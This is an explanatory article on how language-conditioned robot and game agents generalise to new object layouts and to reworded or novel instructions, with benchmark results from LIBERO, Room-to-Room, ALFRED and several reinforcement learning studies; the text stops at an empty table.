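# Generalisation to unseen object placements and to unseen instructions in language-conditioned agents

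## What a language-conditioned agent is

A language-conditioned agent is a program that receives an instruction in ordinary language and an observation of its surroundings, then acts to carry out the instruction. It may control a character in a simulated room or a robot arm above a real table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) calls these instruction-following agents and counts the ability to handle instructions absent from training as part of what makes one effective. Earlier systems parsed the instruction into a formal language and related its parts to objects in the world. Most current agents have no parser and learn from data how to map an instruction and an image to actions. Good results on familiar tasks reveal little about exactly what these agents have learned.

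### Policies and episodes

At each time step the agent receives an observation o, usually one or more camera images and, for robots, often their joint positions as well. It then takes an action a. In a game, the action might be a step or a turn; for a robot arm, it is typically a small movement of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. The policy is the learned function that picks the action. Because the right action depends on the instruction l, the policy takes l as a second input and is usually written π(a | o, l), the probability of action a given observation o and instruction l. Some policies take the last few observations instead of only the latest. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The reward is a number that the environment returns as the agent acts, and in many of these settings it is 1 when the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise.

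One task from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated robot-arm benchmark, shows how an episode runs. The instruction is "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The paper prints the task's complete scene file, which lists a cabinet, a bowl and a plate and gives each a small square of table in which it may start. The squares are 0.05 simulator units on a side for the bowl and the plate, and 0.02 for the cabinet. Each layout places every object somewhere inside its square. The policy then receives the instruction and the first image, returns an action, receives the next image, and so on. Meanwhile, a checker uses the simulator's state to test whether the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. The episode succeeds as soon as both conditions hold, and fails if the policy runs out of steps first.

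That check uses only the physical state, so an experimenter could give the policy a different sentence, or gibberish, and the checker would still score the same drawer and the same bowl. Success means that the world ended up in the right state, for whatever reason.

In this file the task has a single instruction. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the more general case, in which each task has a set of instructions, and each episode begins by drawing an instruction from that set and a starting state from a distribution. An experimenter can therefore change the object placements and keep the wording used in training, or the reverse. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's performance on a task as the probability that some state within the step limit satisfies the checker. The success rate, the share of test episodes in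 which the policy reaches the goal, is an estimate of that probability.

### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

In reinforcement learning the agent makes its own attempts, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, l), the sum of the rewards over an episode, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms estimate whether each action was followed by more or less reward than expected, and make that action more or less probable accordingly.

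Imitation learning needs no reward. It trains the policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, often made by a person steering the robot by remote control. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) states the objective as maximising the average of log π(a | o, l) over the recorded observations, instructions and actions. When the model already has some pretraining, this step is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

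Each method has a characteristic weakness. An imitating policy is trained only on situations that the demonstrators got into. After a small error, the arm may be in a position that no demonstration covered, so the next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. Liu, Gao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. A reinforcement learning agent makes its own mistakes during training and earns reward for recovering from them. But if the only reward comes at the end of a task with several steps, an untrained agent may act for a very long time without earning any. Liu, Zhu and colleagues give this difficulty as their reason for supplying demonstrations with LIBERO.

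It is therefore now common to train a policy first to copy demonstrations and then to improve on reward. Liu, Gao and colleagues started from OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters that had been trained on many demonstrations but did poorly on their pick-and-place task. They fine-tuned it on 140 demonstrations of that task and then applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The 140 demonstrations roughly halved the number of simulated steps that PPO needed, but with enough steps, the policy reached about the same level without these demonstrations.

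Neither objective forces the policy to use l. If the kitchen scene always comes with the drawer instruction in the training data, the image alone predicts the demonstrated action, and a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the data as well as one that uses it. Similarly, a policy trained on reward does not need the instruction if it can infer the goal from the scene. Whether a policy learns to use language therefore depends a good deal on whether its training tasks require it.

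### From a sentence to numbers

A neural network works on numbers, so the sentence must be converted into them. A tokeniser cuts it into words or pieces of words, and a table supplies a list of numbers, called a vector, for each piece. In the simplest design, the table starts out random and training adjusts it along with the rest of the policy. This takes little compute and works well on a small vocabulary. But if "grab" never occurred in training, its vector is still random, even if "pick up" occurred often.

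The alternative is a language encoder already trained on a large amount of text, where "grab" and "pick up" appear in similar contexts and can end up with similar vectors. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used BERT, an encoder of this kind, to turn each LIBERO instruction into a vector of 768 numbers. Replacing the instructions with strings such as "Task 5" made no statistically significant difference. On the suite of long tasks, the average success rate over the course of learning each new task was 0.48 with real sentences and 0.50 with the numbered labels. Their explanation is that the sentence vectors served only to tell the tasks apart. A good encoder therefore allows a policy to treat two wordings alike but doesn't guarantee that it will.

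The network then has to combine the sentence with the image, and there are three common ways to do this. The simplest is concatenation, where the network appends the sentence vector to the image features and passes the longer vector to the next layer.

Feature scaling, usually known as FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), lets the instruction alter the image features. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) compute two vectors, γ and β, from the instruction (this γ is not the discount factor). They then replace the image features F with (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β, where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. This can amplify a feature that matters for "red pepper" across the whole image when the instruction mentions one.

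With attention, the network puts the vectors for the words and the vectors for small patches of the image into one sequence. Each layer then updates every element with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights computed from the elements' contents. Most large robot policies work this way. The network has access to every word at every step, but training may still settle on weights that give the words almost no influence.

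Kim and colleagues found that their attention-only policy for a two-armed robot with three cameras tended to rely on incidental visual cues, so they added FiLM. When they removed it, the robot went for the object named in the instruction 33% of the time on both tasks that tested instruction following, which is the rate expected from guessing among three choices. There were only 12 trials for one task and 24 for the other, but a fall to chance on both is hard to explain as noise.

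### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the internet for tasks such as answering questions about pictures. Developers then train it further to output robot actions. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most of the underlying vision-language models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

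According to *OpenVLA* (2024), earlier robot policies could often cope with new object positions or lighting, but struggled with unfamiliar objects and with instructions they had not been trained on. Models pretrained on internet data handle a far wider range of objects and instructions. Researchers hope that a policy built on such a model will keep some of that range, and much of the testing of these policies measures how much of it remains after robot training.

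Three models come up again and again in this research:

- OpenVLA combines an image encoder with Llama 2, a language model, and trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. It divides the range of each of its seven action dimensions into 256 bins and reassigns the 256 least used tokens of the language model's vocabulary to stand for them, so that it produces an action in the same way as it would produce the next word.
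- OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe from Kim and colleagues, which outputs a run of several actions at once, as continuous values instead of bins.
- π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, trained on a mixture of data from many robots and from the web, and Black and colleagues tested it in homes that were not in that data.

Unusually, π0.5 turns an instruction into movement in two steps. Given a broad request such as "put away the dishes", it first generates a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates actions from the subtask and the observation. The original instruction affects the movements only through the subtask.

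### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence on robot policies comes from LIBERO, a benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues built to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should not forget the earlier ones. LIBERO has 130 tasks, but developers of vision-language-action models mostly use 40 of them, in four suites of ten. They usually train on all the tasks in a suite together rather than in sequence. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations by human operators.

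| Suite | What the ten tasks share | What differs between them | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The objects, and the goal of putting a bowl on a plate | The layout, and which of two identical bowls to move | 220 |
| Object | The action of picking something up and placing it | The object to pick up | 280 |
| Goal | The objects and the layout | The goal | 300 |
| Long | Nothing in particular | Scenes, objects and goals, with several steps per task | 520 |

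A typical instruction from the Object suite is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and one from Long is "put the yellow and white mug in the microwave and close it". The table lists the step limits used in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026). Each task has 50 stored starting states for testing, so a full run over the four suites takes 2,000 episodes.

The suite names can be misleading. All ten layouts in the "Spatial" suite are in the training data, so it does not test whether a policy copes with new layouts. Zhou and colleagues point out that a standard LIBERO test task has the same objects, surroundings, goal and word-for-word instruction as its training task. Only the starting positions change, and by amounts too small to notice by eye. Standard LIBERO therefore barely tests generalisation to new placements and does not test generalisation to new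 phrasings.

Scores on it are now close to the maximum. When Sawada and Kasahara ran the released models themselves, π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 96.7%. Small differences at this level mean little. Kim and colleagues, for example, evaluated their policies at several points during training and reported the best result for each, which raises their figures slightly.

A deliberately tiny policy shows how little language the benchmark demands. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) replaced the language encoder with a table of 40 entries, one per task. The policy had 0.54 million parameters and no pretrained components, yet it reached 95.1%, 2.4 points below the reported score of π0.5, which is about 7,700 times larger. Sawada and Kasahara measured 93.9% when they ran a released version of the small model. Retraining the next larger version from a different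 random start changed its average by about a point, so part of the gap to the large models may be noise.

This shows that the large models could treat their instructions as task numbers too and still score about as well, but it doesn't prove that they do. The suites also differ in how much a policy needs even a task number. In Goal, all ten tasks begin from practically the same image, so a policy has to identify the task from the instruction. In Spatial, the layouts vary from task to task, so a policy could in principle recognise the task from the image and ignore the instruction.

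## How the two tests are built and why they catch different failures

Each test episode pairs an object layout with an instruction, and standard LIBERO barely changes either from training. To test whether a policy can handle a bowl on the other side of the table, or a request for the bowl in different words, an experimenter changes either the layout or the instruction and keeps the other as it was in training.

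### Four cells and two losses

Either half of the pair can be familiar or new, which makes four cells. S stands for the success rate in a cell.

| | Familiar sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar layout** | S₀₀, the baseline | S₀₁, the unseen-phrasing test |
| **New layout** | S₁₀, the unseen-placement test | S₁₁, both changes at once |

The layout loss is S₀₀ − S₁₀, and the phrasing loss is S₀₀ − S₀₁. If a policy succeeds in 90% of familiar episodes, 60% of episodes with new layouts and 45% of episodes with new sentences, its layout loss is 30 points and its phrasing loss is 45 points.

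*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of this measurement. It treats an environment as a family of tasks indexed by a context, a set of values that is fixed for each episode and determines things like the starting state and the reward. Researchers train an agent on one set of contexts and test it on another. The generalisation gap is the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. Here the context is a layout paired with a sentence, and each of the two losses is the generalisation gap when only the layout or only the sentence changes.

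Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will probably have a generalisation gap of zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. They recommend judging policies mainly on test performance, with the gap as a supplement. The gap can also be large because the test episodes are harder in themselves. For example, an object near the edge of the arm's reach is difficult for any policy.

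Each measured loss is also noisy because it is the difference between two estimated success rates. If the true rates are 90% and 80% and each cell has 50 episodes, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 7 points, so a measured loss of 10 points could well be due to chance. With 500 episodes per cell, the size of a full LIBERO suite, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

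The two losses do not determine S₁₁. If the new layout and the new sentence cause failures independently, the success rates relative to the baseline multiply, and the policy above should succeed in 0.9 × (60/90) × (45/90) = 30% of episodes with both changes. If the harder change alone determines the success rate, the policy should succeed in 45%.

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, studied this question for changes such as new lighting, table textures and camera positions. They took the success rate under two changes together, subtracted the lower of the two single-change rates, and divided by that lower rate. In the example, this gives −33% if the failures are independent and 0 if the harder change alone determines the success rate. For 16 of the 21 pairs they tried in simulation, the figure was between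 −6% and 6%, so adding the easier change to the harder one usually made little difference. None of their changes affected the wording of the instruction, so layout and wording may not combine in the same way.

### What "unseen" can mean

Researchers use "unseen" to mean several different things. For placements, the mildest version is a new position drawn from the same region used in training, as in LIBERO's stored test layouts. Xie and colleagues reshuffled the objects between real-robot trials in every condition, including the baseline, so they counted this kind of variation as familiar. Testing on such placements can catch a policy that has memorised exact coordinates, but not much else.

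A harder version puts the object outside the training region. Kirk and colleagues call this extrapolation, as opposed to interpolation within the training range. The difficulty depends on how far outside the region the object is and how wide the region was. A policy trained with the mug all over the left half of the table has a better chance on the right half than one trained with the mug in a single spot.

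The remaining version is the swap, in which another object stands where the target used to be. If the mug and the bowl trade places, both objects and both positions are familiar, and only the pairing is new. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of change combinatorial interpolation. The swap is a good way to catch a policy that associates the word "mug" with a place on the table instead of with how a mug looks.

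Instructions vary in at least as many ways. They can be paraphrases of training instructions, new combinations of known words, or sentences with words that never occurred in training. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, offer a useful way to sort them. They call a change visual if it alters the robot's first images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. One change can be more than one of these:

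| Change | Visual | Semantic | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target object stands somewhere else | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Pick up the carrot" becomes "pick up carrot" | No | Yes | No |
| "Pick carrot" becomes "pick knife", with both in the scene | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Pick bottle" becomes "rotate bottle" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A zucchini replaces the carrot, in the scene and in the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

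Paraphrasing is the only change to the instruction that always keeps the goal fixed. New combinations of known words generally set a new goal, so they belong in a new-goal test. New words may or may not change the goal. Replacing "pick up" with "grab" is a paraphrase, even if "grab" is unfamiliar to the policy, but "zucchini" sets a new goal because it names something the robot has never had to fetch. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction, keeping the original success checker for reworded instructions and using a new one for changed tasks.

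When a policy fails on a paraphrased instruction in a familiar layout, the new wording is the only apparent cause, because the policy has already shown that it can do the task. A failure on "rotate bottle" is harder to diagnose, because the policy may have misread the instruction, or it may have read it correctly but been unable to rotate a bottle.

Some paraphrases are valid only in one layout. Gao and colleagues list "pick up object in sink" as a rewording of "pick up carrot" that leaves the behaviour unchanged. This holds as long as the carrot is the only thing in the sink. Once the objects move, the same words may describe a different goal or none. Anyone who fills the fourth cell by combining new layouts with new sentences has to check that each sentence still describes the intended goal in its new layout.

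Researchers have tested moved objects far more often than reworded instructions. Gao and colleagues compared 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and robot policies. Twelve varied the positions of objects, three varied the wording, and only two did both. Older work on reinforcement learning shows a similar imbalance. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues list, 42 vary the starting state and only 7 involve instructions in language.

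### Which part of the job each change strains

To carry out an instruction, an agent has to work out the goal from the sentence, find the relevant objects in the image, and produce the right movement. A network trained end to end doesn't need to have a separate part for each of these tasks, but treating them separately makes it easier to see what a test can and can't reveal.

When the layout is new but the instruction is familiar, working out the goal is no harder than in training. Finding the object is harder because it appears in a different part of the image and perhaps at a different angle. Moving is also harder because the arm has to take a different path.

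When the phrasing is new but the layout is familiar, the policy has already handled the image and learned the correct movement. The only difficulty is mapping the unfamiliar sentence to the familiar goal.

A policy can therefore pass the unseen-phrasing test by ignoring the instruction. If π(a | o, l) is the same for every instruction l, the policy's success rate in a given layout is the same for every wording of the goal, so its phrasing loss is zero. We would expect a small phrasing loss both from a policy that understands language very well and from one that does not understand it at all.

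### Three toy agents

A small invented example makes this concrete. A mug stands on a table, always in the same spot during training, and the instruction is always "pick up the mug". The new layout puts the mug somewhere else, and the new sentence is "grab the mug". Three agents take the tests:

- The replay agent compares the sentence with its training sentences, chooses the closest in meaning, and plays back the arm motion that it has stored for that one. It never uses the camera.
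- The lookup agent sees and reaches perfectly, but it recovers the goal by searching for the exact sentence in a list. If the sentence is not on the list, the agent stands still.
- The grab-anything agent also sees and reaches perfectly. It ignores the sentence and picks up one of the objects on the table at random.

A second version of the example adds a bowl. Each object has its own fixed spot in training, and half of the episodes ask for the mug and half for the bowl. The new layout moves both objects to spots that were empty before. The success rates, in per cent, are:

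| Agent | Objects | Both familiar | New layout | New sentence | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Lookup | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grab-anything | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replay | 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Lookup | 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grab-anything | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The replay agent fails the placement test and passes the phrasing test, while the lookup agent does the opposite, so neither test can replace the other.

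With one object on the table, the grab-anything agent passes every test, though it would do just as well if the instruction were gibberish. Adding the bowl gives it a wrong object to grab, and its success drops to 50%. Its losses are still zero, since it does equally badly in all four cells, so an experimenter who reported only the losses would rank it as the most robust of the three agents. The two-armed robot of Kim and colleagues behaved much like this without FiLM.

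Besides a second object, the test needs different requests for the same scene, as in LIBERO's Goal suite. Otherwise, an agent could learn to always go for mugs. Even with both, an agent that grabs any object can be detected only from its overall success rate, and poor vision or an imprecise gripper could produce the same rate. A more direct check is to give the policy the wrong instruction and measure how much of its success disappears, which is its language share.

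The result also depends on what an agent does when it doesn't understand an instruction. If the lookup agent responded to unknown sentences by picking up a random object instead of standing still, it would succeed half the time with two objects on the table and every time with one. The same complete failure to understand "grab the mug" can therefore lower the score by 100 points, 50 points or not at all.

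Swapping objects also exposes a failure that small displacements can miss. A better replay agent could use sight to correct the last few centimetres, closing its gripper on whatever is nearest the remembered spot. It would pass a test with small displacements and might seem to recognise the objects, but if the mug and the bowl traded places, it would pick up the wrong one every time.

### The moved coin

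An experiment without any language shows how much an experimenter can learn by moving one object. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a wide variety of generated levels, with the coin always at the far right. The agents became good at the game. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

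Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had led to the same behaviour, so both earned the same reward.

A success rate on unseen placements is hard to interpret without knowing what a policy with the wrong goal would have scored. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, not that it partly understood its task.

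Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. How much variety is needed seems to depend on the game. In a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the corner in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

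Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare counterexamples may not be enough. They call a layout distinguishing if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true one. Suppose a share α of the training layouts is distinguishing and returns run from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal is optimal on all the other layouts, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible return can stop at this agent. The theorem proves only that this can happen and doesn't estimate how often it does.

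One proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training layouts on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. As long as the agent ignores the true goal, these will include distinguishing layouts. In grid-world experiments, agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often, though some still did.

Tests also need distinguishing layouts. If a mug is the only object on the table, "pick up the mug" and "pick up whatever is there" lead to the same action, so an agent that grabs anything passes wherever the mug stands. Similarly, if CoinRun had come with the instruction "collect the coin", paraphrasing it would not have exposed the agent that had learned to run right, because that agent could have ignored the instruction without losing a point.

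Moving the target also misses some failures. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so the agent could not rely on location. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent had learned to look for yellow, and moving the yellow line would not have revealed this.

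### "Seen" and "unseen" in Room-to-Room and ALFRED

Two of the best-known benchmarks for instruction following report separate scores for "seen" and "unseen" conditions. These labels describe the buildings or rooms. The sentences are new in both conditions, so the two conditions do not correspond to the two rows of the four-cell table.

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced Room-to-Room, a test built on routes through photographic scans of real buildings. Three people described each route in writing, which gave 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. The agent reads one instruction and has to stop within 3 metres of the end of the route. The training set covers 61 buildings. The "seen" validation set has 1,020 further instructions for those buildings, while the "unseen" set has 2,349 instructions for 11 other buildings. The best of the original agents succeeded in 38.6% of seen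 episodes and 21.8% of unseen ones. An agent that picked a random direction and walked succeeded in about 16% of episodes on both sets.

The 17-point drop therefore shows how much worse an agent does in a new building when the instruction is already new. It is neither the layout loss nor the phrasing loss. Training instructions could hardly be reused in a new building, since they describe particular doors and hallways. A phrasing test would have been easy to make by training on two of the three descriptions of each route and testing on the third. But the number of instructions in every split is a multiple of three, which suggests that each route's descriptions were kept in the same split.

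Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) analysed the gap in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Their agent succeeded in 88.3% of episodes on the training data, 56.1% on the seen set and 47.5% on the unseen set. The largest fall, 32 points, was between the training data and the seen set, which use the same buildings. This fall combines the effects of new routes and new instructions, and probably a good deal of memorisation, and the official splits offer no way to separate them.

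The researchers ruled out wording as the cause of the smaller drop in success between seen and unseen buildings. They measured how closely each test instruction resembled the training instructions, and found that the seen and unseen sets were about equally close. In both sets, success was higher for instructions that were more like the training ones, so wording did make a difference. But among instructions with the same degree of resemblance, the agent still did better in seen buildings.

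The gap between seen and unseen buildings came from how the buildings looked. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent without images, it scored 38.5% in seen buildings and 41.0% in unseen ones, so the gap disappeared. They then replaced the usual image features with ones that record what kind of thing is in view, such as a wall or a chair, and carry less detail about its appearance. The agent scored 52.6% in seen buildings and 53.3% in unseen ones. Success in unseen buildings has since risen a great deal. *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation by Generating Future-View Image Semantics* (2023) reports 72%, also for new buildings and new instructions together.

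*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of simulated household tasks, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. It has 8,055 demonstrations in 120 rooms, each with at least three written descriptions. The agent and objects start in random places, so even a familiar room has new placements. The validation and test sets share no demonstrations or descriptions with the training set. Their "seen" halves use training rooms, and their "unseen" halves use new rooms, where the objects may also look different. Even a "seen" episode therefore has a new layout and a new sentence, so it belongs in the bottom right cell of the table.

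The first agents did too badly for a comparison between seen and unseen rooms to mean much. The best one completed 4.0% of test tasks in seen rooms and 0.4% in unseen rooms, while people completed 91% of a sample of the unseen-room tasks. By 2022 the best agent had reached 40% in seen rooms and 36% in unseen rooms, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022). The 4-point gap is a rough estimate of how much an unfamiliar room lowers the success rate, but it doesn't measure the effect of an unfamiliar instruction, because both scores include that effect.

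Neither half of ALFRED tests new kinds of task. In *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following*, Corona, Fried and colleagues (2020) noticed that every test task followed a sequence of steps that also occurred in training, such as going somewhere, picking something up, going somewhere else and putting it down. They built a new-goal test by training agents without any tasks that involved fetching two objects, then testing them on those tasks. In familiar rooms, a standard agent completed 10.9% of the steps in ordinary test tasks but only 1.3% in the held-out two-object tasks.

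Recent work still uses "unseen" to mean that the rooms are new. In *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026), for example, an agent completes 88.31% of the "unseen" games in ALFWorld, a text-based counterpart of ALFRED.

Some newer benchmarks test the changes separately. CrafText, a Minecraft-like game (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025), has one test set for paraphrases of training goals and another for new combinations of familiar objects. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) tests both training instructions and paraphrases in new houses. It has no cell for new sentences in familiar houses, but the bottom row of the table gives the phrasing loss just as well, as S₁₀ − S₁₁.

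## Reinforcement learning agents in simulated rooms and games

Agents that learn from reward usually train in a simulator that builds a new layout for every episode, so most studies of them have no familiar layouts to compare with. These studies fill only the bottom row of the four-cell table, where layouts are new. They can therefore measure how much performance drops when the instruction is new, but not when the layout is.

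The success rates from 2017 to 2024 are now only of historical interest, because the networks were small and the language models are long out of date. The experimental designs are still useful. In several of the experiments, agents cope with almost any object layout but fail when the instruction changes.

### Known and new instructions in Doom

In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) built a test world from the first-person shooter Doom. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Each room has five objects, and the agent has to reach the one that fits an instruction such as "Go to the short green torch". The episode ends when the agent reaches any object or after 30 steps. An agent that ignored the instruction and walked to a random object would succeed at most 20% of the time.

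The agents were trained on 55 instructions and tested on another 15, which paired known attributes with known objects in combinations absent from training. For example, an agent that had seen green torches and red pillars might have to find a green pillar. The test therefore measures generalisation to new goals rather than to new phrasings of familiar ones.

Chaplot and colleagues scored known and new instructions separately at three levels of difficulty, always on new maps. They also compared two ways of combining the sentence with the image: plain concatenation and gated attention, a close relative of FiLM. With gated attention, the network uses the sentence to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each of its 64 image feature maps, then multiplies the map by that number. The success rates in per cent, each from 100 episodes, were:

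| Level | Starting positions | Gated attention, known instructions | Gated attention, new instructions | Concatenation, known instructions | Concatenation, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Agent fixed, objects in five fixed spots | 100 | 81 | 100 | 80 |
| Medium | Agent fixed, objects anywhere in view | 89 | 75 | 80 | 54 |
| Hard | Agent and objects anywhere, possibly out of view | 83 | 73 | 24 | 12 |

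On the easy level, a new map only changes which objects appear and their order in the same five spots. On the hard level, the agent may have to turn around and search before it sees the target. The drop from 100% to 83% on known instructions therefore combines the effects of more varied placements and a harder search.

The agent with gated attention scored 19, 14 and 10 points lower on new instructions than on known ones across the three levels. The gap seems to shrink as the rooms get harder, but each difference has a standard error of 4 to 6 points, so the trend may be chance. The concatenation agent scored 24% on the hard level even with known instructions, which is close to guessing, so its score had little room to fall with new ones.

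The learned gates may explain why the agent succeeded on new combinations as often as it did. Particular gates opened for "pillar" or "armor" and responded to these attributes in the held-out instructions too. A network that filters for colour and shape separately can apply both filters to a combination that was absent from its training.

The same experiment also trained agents to imitate an oracle. They did well on the easy level, but on the hard level the gated agent trained on demonstrations scored 36% with known instructions, compared with 83% for the one trained by reward. Adding the oracle's corrections for situations the agent got itself into did not help on the hard level, where it scored 29%. The oracle took the target's position from the game engine and headed straight for it, so its demonstrations contained no searching. The reinforcement learning agents had to learn to search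 on their own, which helped when the target was out of view.

### New verb-object pairs in a 3D room

The phrase "green pillar" combines two properties of one object. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could also combine a known verb with an object it had never applied that verb to. Their agent moves around a simulated room, sees it in the first person and chooses among 26 actions for walking, looking, gripping and turning things. Two objects are placed at random in the room, and only one is correct.

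Hill and colleagues trained an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. "Find a helicopter" meant going within two metres of it and looking at it for five time steps without lifting it. "Lift a helicopter" meant holding it more than half a metre up for two seconds. When they asked the agent to lift the objects it had only been trained to find, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder version, they trained the agent to lift all the objects but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time.

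These are new-goal tests that require little new motor skill. Lifting in this simulator hardly depends on the object's shape, so an agent that has learned to lift a pencil can already make the movement needed to lift a helicopter. When a real robot fails on a new verb-object pair, the cause could as easily be poor hand control as a misunderstood instruction.

The agent did much worse with negation. It learned instructions like "find a box" for all objects, and "find [something that is] not a box" for some of them, always with two objects in the room. When only six objects had appeared in negated training instructions, it obeyed new negated instructions 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It tended to go to the object that the instruction excluded. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects instead of learning how "not" changes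 the meaning of any noun.

More training objects largely cured this. The group then looked for other features of the environment that mattered, and compared agents whose network stayed essentially the same while their surroundings changed:

| Task | What differed | Training instructions (%) | New instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 6 objects in negated training instructions | 100 | 40 |
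| Negation | 40 objects | 97 | 60 |
| Negation | 100 objects | 91 | 78 |
| Putting | Flat grid, whole room seen from above | 99 | 40 |
| Putting | Flat grid, view centred on the agent | 93 | 60 |
| Putting | 3D room, first-person view | 99 | 63 |
| Colour and shape | One still image, choose left or right | 95 | 80 |
| Colour and shape | Agent walks to the object | 100 | 100 |

For the putting comparison, the researchers reduced the set to ten objects, only three of which appeared in putting instructions during training. That probably explains most of the fall from over 90% to 63% in the 3D room. It is also consistent with the negation result, since an agent that learns a verb with only a few objects tends not to apply it to others.

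Centring the view on the agent accounts for most of the gap between the grid and the 3D room. With a centred view, the agent always appears at the same spot in its image, so it does not have to locate itself. Hiding part of the grid without centring the view did not produce the same gain. However, each condition had only five trained agents, and their scores in the grid had a standard deviation of 14 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

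The still-image comparison is cleaner. Both networks had to distinguish objects, such as a red ball and a blue one, whose colour-shape pairs were absent from training. One network walked towards the objects and saw them from many distances and angles in each episode, while the other saw a single frame. Varied views should help with new placements, but here they also helped with new instructions, presumably because the agent learned more reliably what "red" and "ball" look like.

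### From template sentences to human wording

All these instructions came from templates. People vary their wording far more and make typing mistakes. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, tested their method, SHIFTT, by training agents on templates in a similar 3D room and then giving them sentences typed by people.

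In a finding task, the agent had to lift one of two objects, drawn from 80 kinds. In a putting task, it had to place one of three small objects on a bed or a tray. The simulator chose all positions at random, so almost every episode had a new layout, in both training and testing.

Hill and colleagues tested new wording in two ways. First, they replaced nouns in the template with synonyms, so that "Put a train on the bed" became "Put a locomotive on the bunk". The goal stays the same, so this is a proper test of unseen phrasing. Second, they showed people a room and asked them to name the object or write an instruction in their own words. The human sentences contained 557 different words for the finding task, against 82 in the templates, and 180 for the putting task, against 19.

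The agents differed mainly in how they turned the sentence into numbers. Some learned their word representations from the task alone or used fixed random vectors. Others used BERT, with its weights frozen so that training on a few templates could not spoil them. A selection of the success rates, in per cent:

| Language encoder | Finding, template | Finding, synonym | Finding, human wording | Putting, template | Putting, two synonyms | Putting, human wording |
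|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
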